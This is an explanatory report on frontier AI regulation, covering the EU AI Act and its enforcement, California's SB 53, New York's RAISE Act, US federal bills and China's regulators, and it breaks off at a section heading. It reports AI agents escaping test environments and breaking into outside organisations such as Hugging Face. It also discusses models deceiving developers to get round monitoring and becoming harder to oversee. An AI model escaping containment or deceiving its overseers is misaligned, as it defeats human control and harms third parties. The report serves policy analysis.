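The Act calls a model such as GPT or Claude a general-purpose AI model and the company that offers it a provider. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

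A model belongs in this second group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 uses training compute as a substitute. It presumes that a model qualifies once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. A common estimate of that number is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those.

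Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the EU threshold, but below the 10^26 used in some other laws. The model would cross the EU threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens, a sixth of the way through its training.

The formula covers only the main training run. Under the Act's recitals, the total also includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data, so the legal figure will usually be higher. The legal figure excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions, although letting a model work for longer can make it much more capable. Training methods have also improved, so developers can get more capability from 10^25 FLOP now than when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

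The Act allows corrections when the threshold misclassifies a model. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that, as an exception, it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of business users. It can also change the threshold.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notification can be due before training ends. The provider does not need anyone's approval to finish or release the model.

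### What developers must do

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model, and the hardware that holds it, against theft and intrusion

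The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. This list is much broader than the benchmark in the US executive order of June 2026, which measures only hacking. A developer bound by Article 55 remains bound if it publishes the model's weights, although the Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork.

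For models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. It excludes models used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 55 does not define how much risk is acceptable or how many tests are enough. The EU left most of that detail to a code of practice.

### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and contains ten commitments.

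A company that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework, which sets out the levels of risk it will accept and how it will measure them. For each model, it must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own framework. It normally sends the AI Office a report explaining this decision by the time it releases the model. The code also expects outside evaluators to test the model, with some exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

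The code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. A company has two days to make its first report if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

Under Commitment 8, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangement works. It must give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for similar layers of control, but the EU version falls under a statute that carries penalties.

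The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

Signing the code does not change a company's legal duties, so Meta must still comply with Article 55. But a signatory can use the code to show that it complies, whereas other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have done one or the other. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account any commitments the company made under the code.

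The company sets its own acceptable level of risk and runs most of the tests, so the AI Office can challenge a lenient framework only if it understands the model well enough to identify the framework's flaws.

### The AI Office's powers, article by article

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The table shows the powers it has had since 2 August 2026.

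| Article | Power | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | The information received is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk | To require risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
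| 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Suppose a company reports that its new model gives novices no useful help with dangerous pathogens. The AI Office could ask for the test results under Article 91. If the results were insufficient to support the claim, the Office could demand access under Article 92 and test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If those tests raised serious concern, the Commission could require stronger safeguards under Article 93, after giving the company a chance to propose its own solution. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it and restrict the model.

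The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Three percent is about eleven days of revenue, or $1.4 billion for a company with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion. The actual limit could be much lower, because the Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year and the leading AI companies are growing very fast. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

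Unlike the British and American testing centres, the Commission can insist on a test, because a developer that refuses an evaluation under Article 92 risks a fine. On 20 July 2026, the Commission adopted rules for carrying out these evaluations, including how it gets access to a model (Sorainen, 2026).

The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments to the Act, did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

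National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most AI systems, but only the Commission enforces those for general-purpose models. This matters because many countries were slow to prepare. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. A frontier developer deals with one regulator in Brussels and cannot look for a more lenient one elsewhere in the EU.

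### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act also created a scientific panel, separate from the UN panel, to advise the AI Office. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. At least 80% must come from the EU and a few associated countries, with no more than three from any one country, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. According to the European Commission, members must publish declarations of interest, and most work at universities.

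The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but is not being treated as a systemic-risk model. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

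An alert gives the AI Office grounds to investigate but does not force it to. The Commission "may" use its powers to request information and evaluate the model after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office must also tell the Board about any measures it takes. If the Office did nothing, the panel could not open a case or impose a penalty itself. But officials would find it hard to defend ignoring a reasoned warning from 60 experts if the model later caused harm.

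In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission expected these alerts to help it monitor models during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their designers' objectives. The panel met again, in person,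 on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has not announced any qualified alert.

The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a complaint tool for the public. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain under Article 89 if they think the model's provider has broken the rules, as described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A whistleblower could be especially useful where a developer has left an incident out of its reports.

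### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv that the requests also covered cybersecurity and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By 1 September the Commission had approached dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

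On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of stronger measures, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

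In October it became known that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies under scrutiny. Both had disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's questions covered security, including whether models ran in environments they could not escape. Virkkunen said the questions also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

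In a second round of questions in November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, but Regnier would not disclose the number of incidents (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

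On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has used its power to request information, but it has not announced an evaluation, a required measure or a restriction under the other articles.

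### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Any formal case would face a legal obstacle because the agents broke out during tests. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly applies. According to Bot Mutiny, he told Euronews that the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not police the testing itself, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

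The comparison gives a reason to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't show that this law does so. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has put the model on the market, and an agent's escape doesn't do that. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it doesn't fit an accidental connection to the internet well.

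The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A company that later sells a model would then have to answer for risks it ignored during development. The code of practice, which both companies signed, also asks for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope, so a court would still have to reconcile Article 55 with the exemption.

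The Commission's position would be easier if the company had already put the escaped model on sale in the EU, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before that point. This could matter for OpenAI, since one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was its flagship, Sol, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The outcome will also affect companies that use powerful models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them.

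### Staff and technical capacity

Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Other counts from 2026 are similar. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and 黃 describes a 38-person enforcement team. These staff have to read the safety reports of every major developer, follow up incidents and prepare for disputes with well-funded legal teams. They may also have to test models themselves.

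The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser on matters that include model testing. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel or other independent experts to carry out an evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission too. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but the offer was voluntary, and access for ENISA does not give the AI Office its own experience of testing frontier models.

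In an open letter in November, The Future Society and two other civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for more capacity of this kind. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. A false declaration would be illegal, but someone would still have to discover it. The AI Office can apply the compute formula only if it knows the number of parameters and tokens, which companies often keep secret.

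### Too burdensome, or too slow?

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* lists what the largest developers must do, including adversarial testing and disclosing energy use. Developers began complaining about the rules before they applied. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. They feared that complicated rules would make it harder for European firms to compete with American and Chinese ones.

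The opposite complaint became louder after the incidents of summer 2026. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to be more proactive. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, though both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act and that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement.

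For frontier models, the second complaint is stronger. The duties for systemic-risk models fall on a small number of companies, most of which already test for dangerous capabilities and publish safety frameworks. For them, the duties mainly add paperwork and legal risk. This burden is proportionally heavier for a smaller developer such as Mistral, but still small compared with the cost of training a model at this scale. The high-risk rules affect far more businesses, many without a compliance department, and the EU has already postponed those rules.

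Enforcement is slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and more than four months later the Commission was still assessing its answers. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Some of the delay is necessary for a fair procedure, since a company facing a fine of up to 3% of its turnover is entitled to respond to the evidence. A rushed decision that a court later overturned would also weaken the Commission in its next case.

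The burden argument would be stronger if companies kept their best models out of Europe. Meta set a partial precedent when its licences for the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that process images as well as text excluded people and companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation, though the dispute was largely about using personal data for training. In September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. No major developer is publicly known to have withheld a frontier model because of Article 55.

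If a developer kept a model out of the EU, Europeans would lose a useful product and still face some of its risks. Attackers elsewhere could use the model against European networks, and the AI Office would have little power over a provider that sold nothing in the EU. The Commission's leaders have yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, which could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries do not follow. Hiring more testers would carry less of that risk because it would let the AI Office check developers' claims and decide cases faster without adding to developers' legal duties.

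## State laws in the United States and bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. California and New York have passed laws that make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none is law. The two state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with less.

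### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. Legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The bill became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

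*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is also a "large frontier developer".

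A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
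- evade the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight would probably exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal personally directed the model, even if the attack cost $2 billion. Yet such attacks are among the uses of AI that most worry governments.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. But the law sets no thresholds, and a company could apparently comply by explaining that it makes little use of outside assessors. A company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

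When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which for large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The White House's voluntary review, by contrast, happens only shortly before release.

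Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires actual harm, so a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. Harm is not required when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 would probably depend on this exception.

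SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer with no safety duties doesn't get these protections, but can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

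The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, for instance if it fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The statute has no penalty for smaller frontier developers that fail to report or publish. It also does not let the state test a model or delay a release.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, but outsiders can't easily judge how well SB 53 itself is working. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027.

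### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the amendments largely align the law with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

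The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses SB 53's compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires similar frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risks from internal use. However, it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to postpone a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

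New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement names the company's contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The requirement resembles a licence, but the office does not judge whether the model is safe. Large developers share the cost of running the office, which could protect it from budget problems like those at the Commerce Department's testing centre.

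New York's law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By the UN panel's figure, Anthropic takes in $3 million of revenue in about 34 minutes. The law has no section on whistleblowers, so a safety researcher in New York would have to rely on other laws for protection.

New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office can write regulations, but a compulsory kill switch might need a new law because the Act mostly concerns disclosure. Developers have been able to register since 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit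 to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The unit cannot bring a case under the Act before January.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Many outsiders would therefore have wrongly assumed that the state laws covered these models.

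Counting compute more broadly would not obviously bring the models back under the state laws. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which the state laws also count. The post also quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than the threshold. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, like the hypothetical one used to explain the EU's threshold, would be at six times that threshold but outside both state laws.

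Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer. Both statutes define the term by whether a company "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a single model above the threshold is enough. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement about "most" models is consistent with Mythos and Fable having exceeded the threshold. If they did, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer, but most of its duties would apply only to the models above the threshold.

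| Duty | Who has it | For a model below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The framework need not cover the model |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Frontier developers | Lapses |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Lapses |
| Report critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | Lapses; California encourages voluntary reports |
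| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Frontier developers | Continues |
| File a disclosure statement (New York) | Large frontier developers | Needed only if the company also has a frontier model in the state |

SB 53's whistleblower protection also covers risks from models below the law's compute threshold. The part of the law that amends California's Labor Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", which has no compute threshold, while the rest of the law refers to a "frontier model", which does. If Anthropic's safety staff discovered that a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon, an employee who reported this to the attorney general would be protected from dismissal, but SB 53 would not require the company to mention the danger in a transparency report. The protection covers only employees of frontier developers, so it would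 not apply at a company that had never started training a model above the threshold.

Companies may still choose to publish risk assessments of smaller models. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before the law required them. Legislators added a legal duty because those disclosures were not consistent or sufficient, but the duty does not cover models below the threshold.

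A company can calculate compute before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. The threshold also spares small firms and universities. But, as with the EU's threshold, compute becomes a poorer measure of danger as training methods improve, and the developer holds the figures.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. One possible substitute for the compute threshold is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use it to help set common limits on development. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but also warned of drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns from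 reinforcement learning, so as a legal threshold it could miss some of the same models that a compute threshold misses. The EU's approach is safer, because the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the compute threshold. A state could copy this, but it would need staff who can assess models.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government opposes state laws on frontier AI because it worries that overregulation would discourage development. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needed Congress or the courts to remove the laws.

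In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

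The draft would have replaced them with similar federal rules that were broader in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident could count as critical without causing actual harm, and that the deaths or damage in a catastrophe could come from more than one incident. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal proposal on frontier AI so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

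In July, the sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contained a narrower override. It would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

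According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November election and the new Congress. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, released in November, instead sets what *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed.

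The usual argument for a federal override, that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. New York copied most of California's definitions, and a developer could meet both laws' standard incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The argument would be stronger if states began to limit how companies train their models, because a developer cannot easily run one training programme at a different speed for each state.

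On 7 December, the first day of the new session, California lawmakers introduced several AI bills, including SB 27 and AB 1, which builds on SB 53. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. Mowshowitz supports both bills, though he writes that a year earlier he would have worried too much about poor implementation to endorse SB 27. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the June federal draft could conflict with some of the new proposals if Congress adopted it as written.

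### Three bills in Congress and Anthropic's draft

The revised FRONTIER Act now has two competitors: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

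Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web described the draft in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators who need no licence |
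| Who can block a model | The federal government | The federal government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government, through a court |
| Basis for blocking | Danger, without binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Unacceptable danger | Imminent catastrophic risk, proved in court |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | The draft would override some; Anthropic promised to rewrite this |

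The two proposals differ most in whether a developer can release a model when the evidence is unclear. The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, which gives the developer the stronger incentive to settle doubts. Anthropic's draft allows the developer to release the model unless the government persuades a judge that a catastrophe is imminent.

This could matter a great deal for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK institute found that the model could break into its hardest simulated network, in a test with the safeguards off and no defenders present. A licensing body could have withheld approval until OpenAI showed that its safeguards worked, but a judge who had to find an imminent catastrophe would probably have considered the same result insufficient. Requiring proof in court does protect companies from arbitrary or political decisions, which are a real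 concern when the White House has already interfered in another government's tests. A licensing law could also protect developers by letting them appeal to a court after a refusal.

Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. It would be a large legal change, because the June executive order rules out using its review process to create a licence.

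The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent evaluators, which would save the government from hiring many testers. But evaluators have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Companies may need such auditors soon anyway, since the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act avoids the conflict of interest by having government staff test models before a company deploys them, even internally. That would require far more money than the Commerce Department's testing centre has now.

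The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in other respects too. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could help a company in Hugging Face's position. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act also adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors by itself, as a category of catastrophic risk.

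Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, the government-set standards would probably not apply until mid-2028. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could apply simpler duties, such as incident reporting, much earlier.

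Any of these bills would probably have to pass in the new Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes but would normally need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, up to 31 House Republicans. So far, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

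## China's AI regulators and safety bodies

A company in China must pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public, much as Senator Schiff's bill would require for advanced models in the United States. The Chinese review mainly checks for content that is illegal or politically unacceptable. Chinese authorities have also written in growing detail about AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but mostly in documents that don't legally bind developers.

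### Who regulates and who advises

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has more power over the internet, data and AI than any other Chinese regulator, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The CAC reviews AI services before launch and can order a provider to suspend one.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with AI as an industry. By August 2026 China had written nearly 200 key AI standards, and several cities were testing AI ethics reviews, a vice minister said in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026). The national legislature removed the ministry's head, Li Lecheng, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

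The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and sets rules on research ethics. Since December 2023, some projects have needed an extra review by outside experts. These projects include work on highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger people's safety or health. The review takes place during research, which the CAC's review of services offered to the public doesn't cover.

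TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, brings together research institutes, companies and government technical centres to write standards under the CAC's guidance. It isn't a regulator, but the CAC uses some of its documents to decide whether a service may launch.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of research institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It has no power over developers. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) calls it "semi-governmental". It describes itself as representing China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) concluded that the government was apparently presenting it as China's equivalent of the British and American institutes.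 Its members do research and testing under their own names.

The association may already be losing its role abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization would replace the association as China's main channel for AI safety diplomacy. China ratified the organization's founding agreement in November 2026.

### What a developer must do before release

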